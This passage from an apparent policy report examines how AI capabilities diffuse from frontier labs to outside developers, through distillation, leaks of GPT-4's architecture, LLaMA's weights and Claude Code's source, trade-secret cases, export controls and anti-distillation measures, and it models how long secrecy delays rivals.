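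Agents like these could help an outside developer most with turning published methods into a good training run. That work takes patience and many small experiments, and until recently it required scarce staff. Cottier found that the need for expertise was one of the main obstacles to replicating GPT-3. The experiment gives much less reason to think that agents can rediscover what the labs keep secret, because the agents in this contest depended on people publishing their ideas, and a frontier lab's best ideas are not in any public repository.

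Agents don't clearly help outsiders catch up, either, because the labs have the same agents, more chips for the agents to use, and sometimes better models than those they sell. Fourteen thousand chip-hours, a lot for a university group, is almost nothing for OpenAI.

### If the strongest models stay internal

In November 2026, staff at two frontier labs were debating whether to keep their strongest models for internal use. Epoch AI had already noted that distillation would be limited if a lab reserved its best models for itself or for selected customers. Outsiders would then be unable to use those models for distillation or for help with research, while the lab could continue to use them for both.

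If a lab kept a frontier model internal, how much outsiders lost would depend on what it released instead. Selling a smaller model distilled from the internal one would still pass on part of the larger model's ability. Judging by GPT-5 mini, the smaller model could be close to the original on many tasks and weaker on knowledge. Competitors would at least learn what was possible if the lab published benchmark scores for its internal model, but not if it announced nothing. Such knowledge seems to have sped up the work on both large language models and reasoning.

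If the labs stopped releasing better models, a shrinking published lag would no longer be evidence that outsiders were keeping up. For example, if they had stopped on 3 December 2026, the leading closed score on Raschka's index would have stayed at 368. Open-weight developers, starting from 337, would eventually have reached it, and the measured lag would then have been zero, however far ahead the labs' internal models were by then.

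Open-weight models could take over much of what closed models do for outsiders today. They can serve as teachers, and are better than closed models in that a developer with the weights can train on the full probabilities and can't be cut off. The best-measured case of distillation, from R1 into Qwen, used an open-weight teacher. Open-weight models can also do a lot of the practical work. Cloutier and colleagues write that nobody used R1 for anything economically valuable in early 2025, but that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can handle many of the programming and agent tasks on which Anthropic built its revenue. They note that Fireworks, which runs open models for customers, processes over 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March 2026.

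A university group that lost access to closed models would then at first be using tools about three months older, or perhaps six months older on private tests and unfamiliar tasks. There is little direct evidence on research work. Prime Intellect tested only closed models, which scored about 5 to 7 points higher on Epoch AI's index than Kimi K2.6, the best open-weight model with a score at the time.

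Without Claude and GPT, Moonshot would have no stronger model to learn from. It already has the strongest open-weight model, so distilling that model into its next one would teach it little. It would be in the same situation as a frontier lab, but with far fewer chips. If Moonshot's progress depends heavily on Claude and GPT, its next models would improve more slowly, and so would those of every developer that relies on its releases. If the ministry in Beijing is right that the progress is mostly China's own, losing Claude and GPT would barely slow Moonshot or those developers.

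## What leaks and theft pass on

Leaks from AI companies have given outsiders facts about models, and in one important case the models themselves, but little of what they need to train better ones. The best-known leaks concern the architecture of GPT-4, the weights of Meta's LLaMA and the source code of Anthropic's Claude Code. Two engineers at American AI companies have also faced prosecution, one for stealing trade secrets and one over a hidden recorder. No public evidence so far shows that a rival developer received usable secrets from either engineer.

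### Five kinds of leaked information

The value of a leak depends on what gets out. This table goes roughly from the least useful information to the most useful:

| What leaks | Work it saves | What the rival still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| That a method works | Deciding whether to try it | Find the method |
| The outline of an architecture | Testing other designs | Choose the settings, make training stable, find data, write the code, train |
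| Settings and data recipes | Many trial runs | Collect the data, write the code, train |
| Training code | Weeks or months of engineering | Get the data and chips, train |
| Weights | The whole training run | Find chips to run the model, and learn to build the next one |

The order is only rough, because different developers lack different things. Cottier's estimates for GPT-3, for instance, suggest that just seeing the model work saved DeepMind and Google more time than the groups that copied the model lost by not having its training code.

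A university group would gain most from the weights. It can't afford a 10²⁵ FLOP training run, no matter how good its instructions are, but it can start fine-tuning leaked weights the same day. A company like Moonshot, whose own models are only months behind, might gain more from a description of how a lab filters its data than from the weights of last year's model.

The most useful items, model weights, are also the hardest to carry away. The weights of a model with 1.8 trillion parameters take up about 3.6 terabytes at two bytes each, and a security team can watch for transfers of that size. An idea of the kind Amodei described, which takes only a few lines of code, can be passed on in conversation.

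### The report on GPT-4

OpenAI withheld GPT-4's architecture in March 2023, and details began to leak within about three months. In June George Hotz, who founded a self-driving company, claimed that GPT-4 combined eight models of 220 billion parameters each. Soumith Chintala, a co-founder of the programming library PyTorch, replied that he "might have heard the same". In July Patel and Wong (2023), in *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, gave SemiAnalysis subscribers a fuller account. Its contents soon leaked from behind the paywall, and The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023) lists the main figures:

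| Feature | Reported figure |
|---|---|
| Parameters | about 1.8 trillion, in 120 layers |
| Experts | 16, with about 111 billion parameters each |
| Experts used per token | 2 |
| Training text | about 13 trillion tokens |
| Training cost | about $63 million |
| Chips used to run the model | clusters of 128 |

OpenAI has not confirmed these figures. The June and July accounts give about the same total size, since 8 × 220 and 16 × 111 both come to about 1,770 billion, but different numbers of experts. Chintala had also heard that the experts were trained on different kinds of data and tasks, whereas experts are usually trained together and the model learns how to divide the work among them. A developer who started building in June could have made something quite different from what the July report describes.

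The account of the data was even vaguer. It named two public collections of web text, CommonCrawl and RefinedWeb, and repeated speculation about Twitter, Reddit, YouTube and a large set of textbooks. A rival could learn from it where to look for data, but not which data to keep.

### How a mixture of experts saves compute

An ordinary Transformer, which researchers call dense, uses all its parameters for every token. Besides attention, each layer has a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately and usually holds most of the parameters. A mixture-of-experts model replaces the single feed-forward network with several parallel ones, the experts, and adds a small network called a router. With two experts per token, a layer works like this:

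1. The router gives every expert a score for the current token, x.

2. It picks the two experts with the highest scores, A and B, and converts their scores into weights g that add up to 1.

3. Only those two experts process the token. The output is

y = g_A · E_A(x) + g_B · E_B(x)

where E_A(x) and E_B(x) are the two experts' results. If the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, the output is 60 percent of one result plus 40 percent of the other. With 16 experts, the other 14 do no work on this token, though the router may choose them for the next one.

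According to the reported figures, GPT-4 used 2 × 111 = 222 billion expert parameters for each token, plus the attention parameters that all tokens share. Training on 13 trillion tokens therefore took at least 6 × 222 billion × 13 trillion ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, over 50 times as much as GPT-3. A dense model with 1.8 trillion parameters would have taken about 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about eight times as much as GPT-4. The efficiency gain is probably less than eightfold, because a dense model of that size would probably perform better than GPT-4.

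Patel and Wong think OpenAI chose the design mainly to make the model cheaper to run. A dense model has to read every parameter from memory for each token it writes. They calculate that even eight H100s can't run a trillion-parameter dense model at 33 tokens a second, which would be enough for a fast reader. The practical limit on that hardware is around 300 billion parameters. They write that GPT-4 kept up with human readers on older A100 chips, at $0.06 per 1,000 tokens, because it didn't use most of its parameters for any given token.

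The design reduces arithmetic but not storage. At two bytes per parameter, GPT-4's weights would fill 45 chips that have 80 gigabytes of memory each. A group with one eight-chip machine couldn't have run the model at that precision, let alone trained it, so the design was most useful to developers who already had a lot of hardware.

### Whether the GPT-4 leak helped anyone

Patel and Wong claimed that OpenAI kept the architecture closed because others could replicate it, not because it endangered humanity. They expected Google, Meta, Anthropic and several Chinese companies to have equally capable models soon. But the technique was already public. The Decoder pointed out that the idea was nearly 30 years old and that Google had used it in its Switch Transformer language model.

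These two points are consistent if the secret was OpenAI's choice of technique rather than the technique itself. Researchers had published many ways to improve a Transformer, and a rival could not know which were worth using at GPT-4's scale. A mixture of experts was not the obvious choice in mid-2023, when Patel and Wong wrote that they could easily name 50 companies training dense models. The report gave those companies evidence that the leading developer had chosen a mixture of experts instead.

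It did not persuade all of them. A year later Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, its largest model at the time, as a dense Transformer, saying it had avoided a mixture of experts to keep training stable. One common difficulty with a mixture of experts is that the router sends most tokens to a few experts, and the others learn very little. Developers have to even out the load without making the model worse, and they can't learn how to do that from the number of experts in someone else's model.

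Earlier published research could explain the design of Mixtral 8x7B without the leak. The French company Mistral AI released the model in December 2023, five months after the report. Each layer has eight experts and uses two of them for each token, so the model uses about 13 billion of its 47 billion parameters per token. Google had described a model that sent each token to two experts, GShard, in 2020, and Mistral's own paper compares Mixtral's layers to GShard's. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, had also co-written a 2022 DeepMind study of how such models improve with scale.

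Mistral therefore probably learned little or nothing technical from the report. The report may have made the company more confident that the approach was worth the money, but outsiders cannot check this. Open developers soon built models sparser than the leaked design. DeepSeek-V3, released a year after Mixtral, uses about one in 18 of its parameters for each token, compared with roughly one in eight in the reported version of GPT-4.

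### LLaMA's weights

In February 2023, Meta published a paper describing LLaMA's architecture, training settings and data mix, but researchers had to apply for the weights. About a week later, someone posted a link to download the weights on the forum 4chan. Training the largest version, which had 65 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens took about 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly twice as much as GPT-3. Anyone who downloaded the files could use the model without repeating that training.

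People quickly found ways to run the models at home. Storing each parameter in 4 bits instead of 16 shrinks the smallest model, which has 7 billion parameters, from 14 gigabytes to about 3.5. A free program called llama.cpp could then run it on a laptop.

Fine-tuning was also cheap. Researchers at Stanford trained the smallest version of LLaMA on 52,000 examples of instructions and answers that an OpenAI model had written. The result, Alpaca, followed instructions much better than LLaMA did and cost less than $600 to make, including the cost of generating the examples.

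Some of this would have happened without the leak, because academics could get the weights from Meta. In July 2023 Meta released the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download and use commercially. For people Meta would not have approved, the leak brought access forward by about four months.

None of these projects showed anyone how to train a better base model. Alpaca's makers changed how LLaMA answered, but the model's knowledge still came almost entirely from Meta's training run. Developers who wanted to train a similar model from scratch relied on the LLaMA paper. RedPajama followed the paper's description to assemble a public collection of 1.2 trillion tokens, and another group used that collection to train a copy, OpenLLaMA. Both groups could have done this even if the weights had never leaked.

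### Claude Code's source

In March 2026 Anthropic published the source code of Claude Code through a packaging mistake. This software gives Anthropic's model its standing instructions, lets it read files and run commands, selects what to keep in its limited working memory, and prompts the user for permission before risky steps. The model runs on Anthropic's servers, so the leak did not include its weights, training data or training code.

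A competitor could still use the code to improve its own product, because good software of this kind can help the same model complete more programming tasks. A developer could adapt Anthropic's solutions to an open-weight model without any training. The code might also help developers build practice environments for reinforcement learning that resemble the real product. But it doesn't reduce the compute needed to train a model as good as Claude. Customers could also already observe much of what the program did, because it runs on their own computers.

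### How much a description is worth

Most leaks of methods consist of descriptions rather than working programs. Researchers at Meta and the University of Edinburgh measured how far descriptions help AI agents in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, which they built from the first 21 records of the NanoGPT speedrun. In each of 19 tasks, an agent starts with the program that held one record and tries to match the next. It may get no hint, or one or more of these:

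- pseudocode, which sets out the changes as simplified program steps

- a description of the changes in ordinary prose

- a short paper about them.

The score is the share of the human improvement that the agent recovers:

share = (t₁ − t) / (t₁ − t₂)

Here t₁ is the old record, t₂ is the next human record and t is the agent's time. If people cut the time from 10 minutes to 8 and the agent reaches 9.2, it has recovered 40 percent of the improvement.

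Without hints, no agent recovered more than 20 percent on average. The next table shows the average scores with hints for the search method that did best overall, in which the agent tries several versions of its program at once and repairs the ones that crash.

| Model | Pseudocode | Prose | Short paper | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 43% | 17% | 25% | 46% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 16% | 7% | 20% | 41% |
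| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23% | 16% | 16% | 26% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 18% | 14% | 19% | 20% |

The pseudocode helped o3-mini far more than either kind of text did. This fits the ranking of leaks above, in which information is more useful the closer it is to a working program. The other models' results are less consistent. R1 often did worse with a single hint than with none, apparently because it attempted complicated changes and wrote faulty code. Giving the agents documentation for an unfamiliar attention library didn't help either, and o3-mini's score on the record that depended on that library fell from 10 to 6 percent.

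The agents also depended heavily on having good code to start from. In a separate test, o3-mini got all three hints but had to build each improvement on its own earlier program instead of the human one. It recovered about 60 percent of the first speedup, 20 percent of the second, and none of the third. When it started from the human program, it recovered 60 percent of the second. Readers of the GPT-4 report were worse off than these agents because they had a description of the finished model but none of its code.

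These scores come from early-2025 models. A year later, Prime Intellect's agents beat the human record on the speedrun's optimizer track by combining published methods. That was a different task, so the results are not directly comparable, but AI agents have become much better at turning a known idea into working code. A leaked description is probably more useful to an outsider now than in 2025, because agents can try dozens of ways to fill in the missing details.

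### The conviction of Linwei Ding

Public knowledge of theft comes mostly from prosecutions, which cover only people who were caught. Someone who memorised a short idea and took it to a new employer would probably never appear in court.

The most detailed case involves Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential information to a personal account between about May 2022 and April 2023. During that time he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and began founding another. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven counts of stealing trade secrets.

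In August the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out all seven espionage convictions for lack of evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports. Chhabria found that the evidence "merely suggested" an intent to make money off that government, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

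The trade-secret convictions stand. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing. In October the State Department imposed sanctions on his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

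The documents covered Google's own AI chips, systems of graphics chips, networking hardware, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one computer. Such secrets could help a company build a cluster and keep its chips busy, which lowers the cost of training. They don't include the training methods or data that make a model learn more from each operation.

Prosecutors said the files would let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process" of a supercomputer that had taken Google over ten years to build, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). The defence replied that more than 160,000 employees could open many of the documents and that patents had already disclosed some of the contents. A defence expert, Steve Novak, told the jury it was "very implausible" that anyone could replicate even parts of the system from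 the files.

Prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding forwarded the documents to anyone or opened them after uploading them, according to The Wire China, a business magazine. They did allege that he made a video explaining Google's technology as if it were his own product. He shared it with MiraclePlus, a Chinese start-up programme, and one of its executives watched it. So some information may have got out, though a demonstration for investors reveals much less than a set of design documents.

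The same account suggests that this kind of expertise is hard to transfer. One Chinese investment firm rejected Ding's project because the pitch left out many technical points. A recruiter had earlier relayed a company's worry that people from Google might struggle elsewhere, because Google builds most of its own infrastructure. A rival with Ding's files would have had the same problem, since many of them described chips that only Google designs.

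Employees can also pass on what they remember. When Ding's business partner asked about Google's internal library, Ding replied in a message that the documents were confidential but that knowledge was not, once a person had left the job. He was too confident, because American trade-secret law can protect information that an employee has memorised. But this channel is harder to police, since a conversation between colleagues leaves no record like the logs of uploaded files that prosecutors could show the jury.

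### The recorder at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. The FBI suspected Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had joined the company in July 2025, and officers arrested him on 9 October. The Justice Department's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) sets out the allegations. Someone had wrapped the device in toilet paper and installed it around 28 September, and its contents were encrypted. Alfozan was not authorized to attend meetings in the room, but security cameras showed him near it on several dates.

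Prosecutors charged Alfozan with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations, a charge that carries up to five years in prison. They have not charged him with espionage or stealing trade secrets. He has pleaded not guilty, and Judge Chhabria, who also presided over Ding's trial, has set the trial for 20 January 2027, according to *Former OpenAI engineer accused of planting a bug faces trial in January* (Constantin, 2026).

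A magistrate judge ordered Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond on 24 November. In their motion, his lawyers said prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or acting as an agent of Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors replied that the defence wrongly assumed their investigation was complete, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), which draws on CNBC's coverage. Prosecutors have since asked a judge to return him to custody because of his ties to Saudi Arabia, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*.

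Executives used the room to discuss unpublished research, product plans and the company's technical progress. A rival could learn from a recording of such meetings which methods work, what OpenAI plans to do next, and perhaps the outline of a design, but could hardly get a dataset or a training program from it. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Charged Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it has no indication that Alfozan improperly accessed or took model weights, source code or customer data. It is not publicly known what the device recorded in its roughly two days behind the television, or whether anyone listened to it.

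## How long secrecy and restricted access delay others

Secrecy delays other developers by months if they rebuild what a frontier lab hides, and by years if some of the gains never reach them. Nobody has measured which is more typical. Governments can lengthen the delay by limiting chips, information or access to models, but each of these measures leaves some channels open. In November 2026, people close to two Chinese developers said that defences against distillation had already slowed the developers' work and that new US chip rules could add months.

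### The access and performance effects

Pilz and colleagues use a simple model to show what happens as training gets more efficient. It has three kinds of developer: a few very large spenders, companies with moderate budgets, and individuals or academic groups with small ones. An investment of i dollars gives the performance

p = fₐ(fₕ(i))

where fₕ converts dollars into compute at current chip prices, and fₐ converts compute into performance with current methods. Both functions improve over time. The access effect lets more developers reach a given performance, and the performance effect lets the largest spenders reach new abilities first.

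Suppose a frontier lab trains the first model that can break into well-defended computer networks. Some years later a mid-sized company can train one that is just as good, and later still an individual can. By the time the company can do this, the lab may have trained a model with a more dangerous ability.

In their basic model, Pilz and colleagues assume that budgets stay constant, that everyone gets the same efficiency gains, and that developers can use only the models they train themselves. They then relax each assumption. The largest companies have increased their budgets fastest and keep some methods secret, which widens their lead. APIs and released weights let people use models they could never have trained. A lead also shrinks where performance reaches a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99 percent accuracy since the early 2000s, so a better one would add little.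 In trading or in court, however, a slight advantage over an opponent can be worth a lot.

Pilz and colleagues base their policy conclusions on what they call the critical period, the time between the discovery of a dangerous ability and its spread to malicious or irresponsible users. They want governments to make the largest developers test for such abilities and share the results, and governments would then use the period to prepare. For example, developers could use their stronger models to find software flaws before attackers do, and governments could have companies screen orders for synthetic DNA. Some abilities may favour attackers so strongly that no defence works. For these, Heim and Pilz suggest in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities* that governments may need to "buy time", partly by limiting irresponsible actors' access to compute.

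### Calculating the delay

Suppose a new ability takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train with today's best methods, and an outside developer can afford 10²⁴. At DeepSeek-V3's cost per operation, those amounts are about $160 million and $1.6 million. If the outsider's methods become g times as efficient each year, its wait in years is

T = ln(10²⁶ / 10²⁴) / ln g

A threefold yearly gain is close to the usual estimate for pre-training, and it gives 4.61 / 1.10 ≈ 4.2 years. Other assumptions change the result a great deal:

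| Assumption | Yearly gain | Starting cost in FLOP | Wait in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| The outsider gets every gain at once | 3 | 10²⁶ | 4.2 |
| It gets every gain six months late | 3 | 10²⁶ | 4.7 |
| It gets half of each gain, in log terms | 1.73 | 10²⁶ | 8.4 |
| It gets every gain, and distillation cuts the starting cost tenfold | 3 | 10²⁵ | 2.1 |
| It gets half of each gain, with the same help from distillation | 1.73 | 10²⁵ | 4.2 |

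If efficiency triples each year and an outsider gets half of that gain in log terms, the outsider improves by a factor of √3 ≈ 1.73 a year and needs two years to make one year's full progress. Mertens and colleagues compared small models and found a roughly equal split between shared progress and company know-how, but they couldn't tell how long the companies kept their advantage.

A fixed lag delays other developers only by its own length. DeepSeek rebuilt OpenAI's reasoning method in four months, and if every secret lasted that long, secrecy would add four months to the wait. Gains that never spread add four years in this example. A lab that wants a long lead therefore has to keep finding new secrets or stop some from ever spreading.

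Tenfold is also a generous estimate of the saving from distillation. A threefold saving, which is closer to Epoch AI's guess, would shorten the wait by one year if the outsider gets every efficiency gain. Outsiders also can't start distilling a model with a new ability while the lab keeps that model internal.

The calculation doesn't account for hardware getting cheaper. If a dollar buys 1.4 times as much compute each year, the wait falls to 3.2 years with the whole gain and 5.2 years with half of it. If the outsider's budget also doubles every year, the waits fall to 2.2 and 2.9 years, so losing half the gain adds only nine months. Secrecy therefore delays a fast-growing company much less than a university group whose budget stays flat.

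Scale-dependent gains could lengthen the wait, because an outsider with a small budget may not get the threefold rate even if it knows every method. Forethought calculated a slower rate for a fixed budget, a doubling every 13 months, at which the wait would be about seven years. That rate comes from far smaller training runs, so it may not apply at 10²⁴ FLOP.

### The meek-models argument

A developer that never catches up in compute might still catch up in ability. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that models trained on small fixed budgets, which they call "meek", will eventually perform almost as well as the best ones. They start from a scaling law for the loss:

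L(C) = 1.7 + 1070 · C^(−0.155)

In one scenario, two developers each start with $1,000, enough for about 10²⁰ FLOP. Each year, hardware provides both with 1.4 times as much compute per dollar, and their algorithms become 2.8 times as efficient. The leader also increases its spending 3.6-fold a year, while the other developer continues to spend $1,000. The leader's loss falls faster at first but soon has little room to fall further, while the other developer's loss keeps falling and the gap narrows.

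With these figures, the gap peaks after 3.3 years. (Murray, in *The rise of smaller 'meek models' could democratize AI systems*, reports roughly five.) An older scaling law with a smaller exponent puts the peak at about ten years. The argument assumes that all algorithmic progress is shared, but the same equation can show what happens if only half of it, in log terms, reaches the meek developer:

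| Years | Gap in loss if all algorithmic gains spread | Gap in loss if half spreads |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 0.06 |

The gap still closes, but after ten years it is more than twice as large. The leader's spending can't grow at the assumed rate for 20 years, since $1,000 growing 3.6-fold a year would reach about $110 trillion, roughly the world's yearly economic output. This doesn't weaken the conclusion much, because Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson find that stopping the growth in spending after five years makes little difference to the gap.

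They themselves raise a more serious objection, which is that the loss measures how well a model predicts a fixed body of human text. Developers now also train models by reinforcement learning and on data from other models, and nobody knows whether the same ceiling applies there. Models with similar loss can also differ greatly in an ability such as arithmetic, because few tokens in ordinary text depend on it.

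The evidence from real models is mixed. Among models that cost users between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens, the best one narrowed its gap with the best model at any price. Among models with equal numbers of parameters, the gap seemed to stay constant or grow. The price comparison is better evidence about customers than about developers, since a company can offer a cheap model that was expensive to train.

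### When the gap closes and when it grows

In July 2026, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, showed that the result depends on how one measures ability. Let P(C) be performance at compute C, and let the leader's effective compute grow by a factor b each year and the outsider's by a smaller factor a, where both are above 1. They call a metric "meek" if

P(bᵗ C₀) − P(aᵗ C₀) → 0 as t grows

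Every metric with an upper limit, such as a test scored from 0 to 100 percent, is meek. A metric without an upper limit is generally meek only if it grows more slowly than log log C, where C is compute. A hundredfold increase in compute, from 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP, raises log log C by only 2 percent.

The gap between two models can shrink on one metric while growing on another. If a model fails each step of a long task with probability ε, it has a 50% chance of finishing one with about 0.69/ε steps.

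| | Outsider | Leader | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success per step, now | 99% | 99.9% | 0.9 points |
| Task length, now | 69 steps | 690 steps | about 620 steps |
| Success per step, after errors fall tenfold | 99.9% | 99.99% | 0.09 points |
| Task length, after errors fall tenfold | 690 steps | 6,900 steps | about 6,200 steps |

People who need help with single steps will soon hardly notice which model they are using, but those who want to delegate a month's work will still want the leading developer's model. Similarly, outsiders will eventually reach the threshold for some dangerous abilities, such as guiding a novice through the key steps of making a biological weapon. The leader may stay ahead when the harm depends on using a better model to outmanoeuvre a defender.

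Fogelson and colleagues also consider secret methods, and conclude that outsiders still catch up on meek metrics in the long run, provided that shared algorithmic progress doesn't stop altogether. Their definition is even more permissive, since cheaper hardware alone would keep a above 1. But "in the long run" could mean decades, and the gap usually widens before it narrows. The result is therefore little help in judging whether secrecy could protect a lead for the two or three years that a government or company might care about most.

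### What each policy closes

Governments and companies have several ways to slow the spread of abilities:

| Measure | What it restricts | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Compute thresholds in law | Very large training runs without oversight | Efficient, distilled or specialised models below the threshold |
| Chip export controls | Large runs and experiments on US chips | Papers, released weights, model outputs, Chinese chips, smuggling |
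| Security for algorithmic secrets | Hacking, copied files, hidden recorders | Hiring, independent discovery |
| Limits on publication | Papers and released weights | Publication by others, knowledge that a method works |
| Measures against distillation | Mass collection of a lab's outputs | Other companies' models, resold conversations, open weights |

The EU's AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models above a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, and American rules have used 10²⁶. As methods improve, equally capable models can be trained with less compute and fall below a fixed threshold. If efficiency triples each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today will take under 10²⁵ in 2.1 years. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the EU threshold, and that GPT-5, which scored about the same, took well above it. Thresholds also exclude some specialised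 models. Pilz and colleagues note that AlphaFold, the predecessor of AlphaFold 2, took only about 10²⁰ FLOP, and that similar biological tools could help someone design a weapon.

The United States has both loosened and tightened its chip policy towards China in 2026. In January the government relaxed its review of some chip exports to China, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*. In June it held off blacklisting DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to avoid friction with Beijing, according to Stan's *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (2026). On 19 November a new rule targeted Chinese companies that rent American chips abroad. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre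 they know will provide Chinese-headquartered companies with more than a set amount of computing power. Data centres that already exceed the limit have 90 days to get a licence.

The limit equals about 750 H100s or 330 B200s, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026). At 40 percent of their peak speed, 750 H100s would need about 39 days to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, seven and a half months for a run the size of Kimi K2.5's, and more than ten years for 10²⁶ FLOP. The rule counts data centres as one if they are networked to share work, so a developer probably couldn't avoid it by splitting one large run between sites, but could still run separate experiments in unconnected ones.

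The same rule formally removed an export classification for AI model weights, which the government had announced in January 2025 and never enforced. Controls on chips can limit how many of a paper's ideas a developer can test, but they can't stop the developer from reading the paper or downloading weights.

Better security protects secrets from theft. Toner told the Senate that in 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal communication channels and took information about how the company develops its technology. In 2026 hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American labs, so a lab's own security doesn't protect what its suppliers hold. Toner wants clearer law on how far companies may vet and monitor staff, but warns against measures that would drive away the foreign researchers American labs rely on. Neither security nor vetting stops people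 from taking what they know to a new job.

Limits on publication would change little at labs that already publish almost nothing about their leading models. They would affect open-weight developers more. Pilz and colleagues recommend that labs give weights only to responsible researchers, because nobody can recall weights after a public release. But a limit in one country doesn't bind developers elsewhere, and several of the strongest open-weight models come from China.

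### The 2026 measures against distillation

OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to stop Chinese developers from training on their models' answers, and in September the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published advice on detecting the practice. They describe a grey market of proxies, called "transfer stations", that hide where requests come from. According to Just Security, when Anthropic banned accounts, new ones replaced them within hours, and one network ran more than 20,000 accounts at a time. Just Security proposes blacklisting the Chinese companies involved and eventually barring them from dealing with American firms, but concedes that blacklisted Chinese companies have set up new, unrestricted subsidiaries within weeks.

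The defences may be working better than that history suggests. A person quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) said Zhipu AI missed its November target for GLM-5.5 partly because of them. The new chip rule could push the release into 2027. Moonshot expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing.

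This is some of the most direct evidence so far that losing access slows outsiders down, but it comes from anonymous sources, and a company running late has reason to blame the US government. The reports also don't separate the two causes well, since a chip shortage would delay GLM-5.5 even if Zhipu AI had never distilled anything.

Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*, reports that Moonshot has begun to distil Google's and Meta's models instead and is looking for computing capacity in Europe. Developers can also buy other people's conversations with a model. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers this harder to stop than direct collection. So defences at one or two labs may set a rival back somewhat in time and quality, but the rival can still get outputs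 to train on. Preventing that would require every company with a strong model to act, including those that release weights.

### What secrecy costs

Hiding methods slows the labs as well as their rivals. The NanoGPT speedrun drew on techniques from Google and DeepSeek, and frontier labs can use what its contributors find. If every developer stopped publishing, each would have to repeat more of the others' failed experiments. Defences against distillation can also hinder ordinary users. Academics routinely train on commercial models' outputs for research, which companies largely accept, and Toner expects stricter detection to block some legitimate customers by mistake.

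Secrecy can also hide risks from people who need to know about them. If a lab finds a dangerous ability in an internal model and tells no one, a government may not know that Pilz and colleagues' critical period has begun, and so can make little use of it. Toner argues that labs can protect their methods without hiding their risks. Governments mainly need test results, the goals that developers train models to pursue, the reasons for thinking a model is safe, and how much of the lab's research AI is automating. Little of this would help a competitor build a better model. A lab could show any sensitive parts to officials or to an auditor bound by a confidentiality agreement.

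A longer lead gives more power to whoever holds it. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson describe a "governance window", in which only a few large organisations have the strongest models and can work out safety procedures before those models reach everyone else. They add that small groups could also accumulate power during this window. Fogelson and colleagues expect the advantage to last longest for abilities with no upper limit, where the companies or countries that can afford the most compute could set the terms on which others use AI and keep much of the profit.
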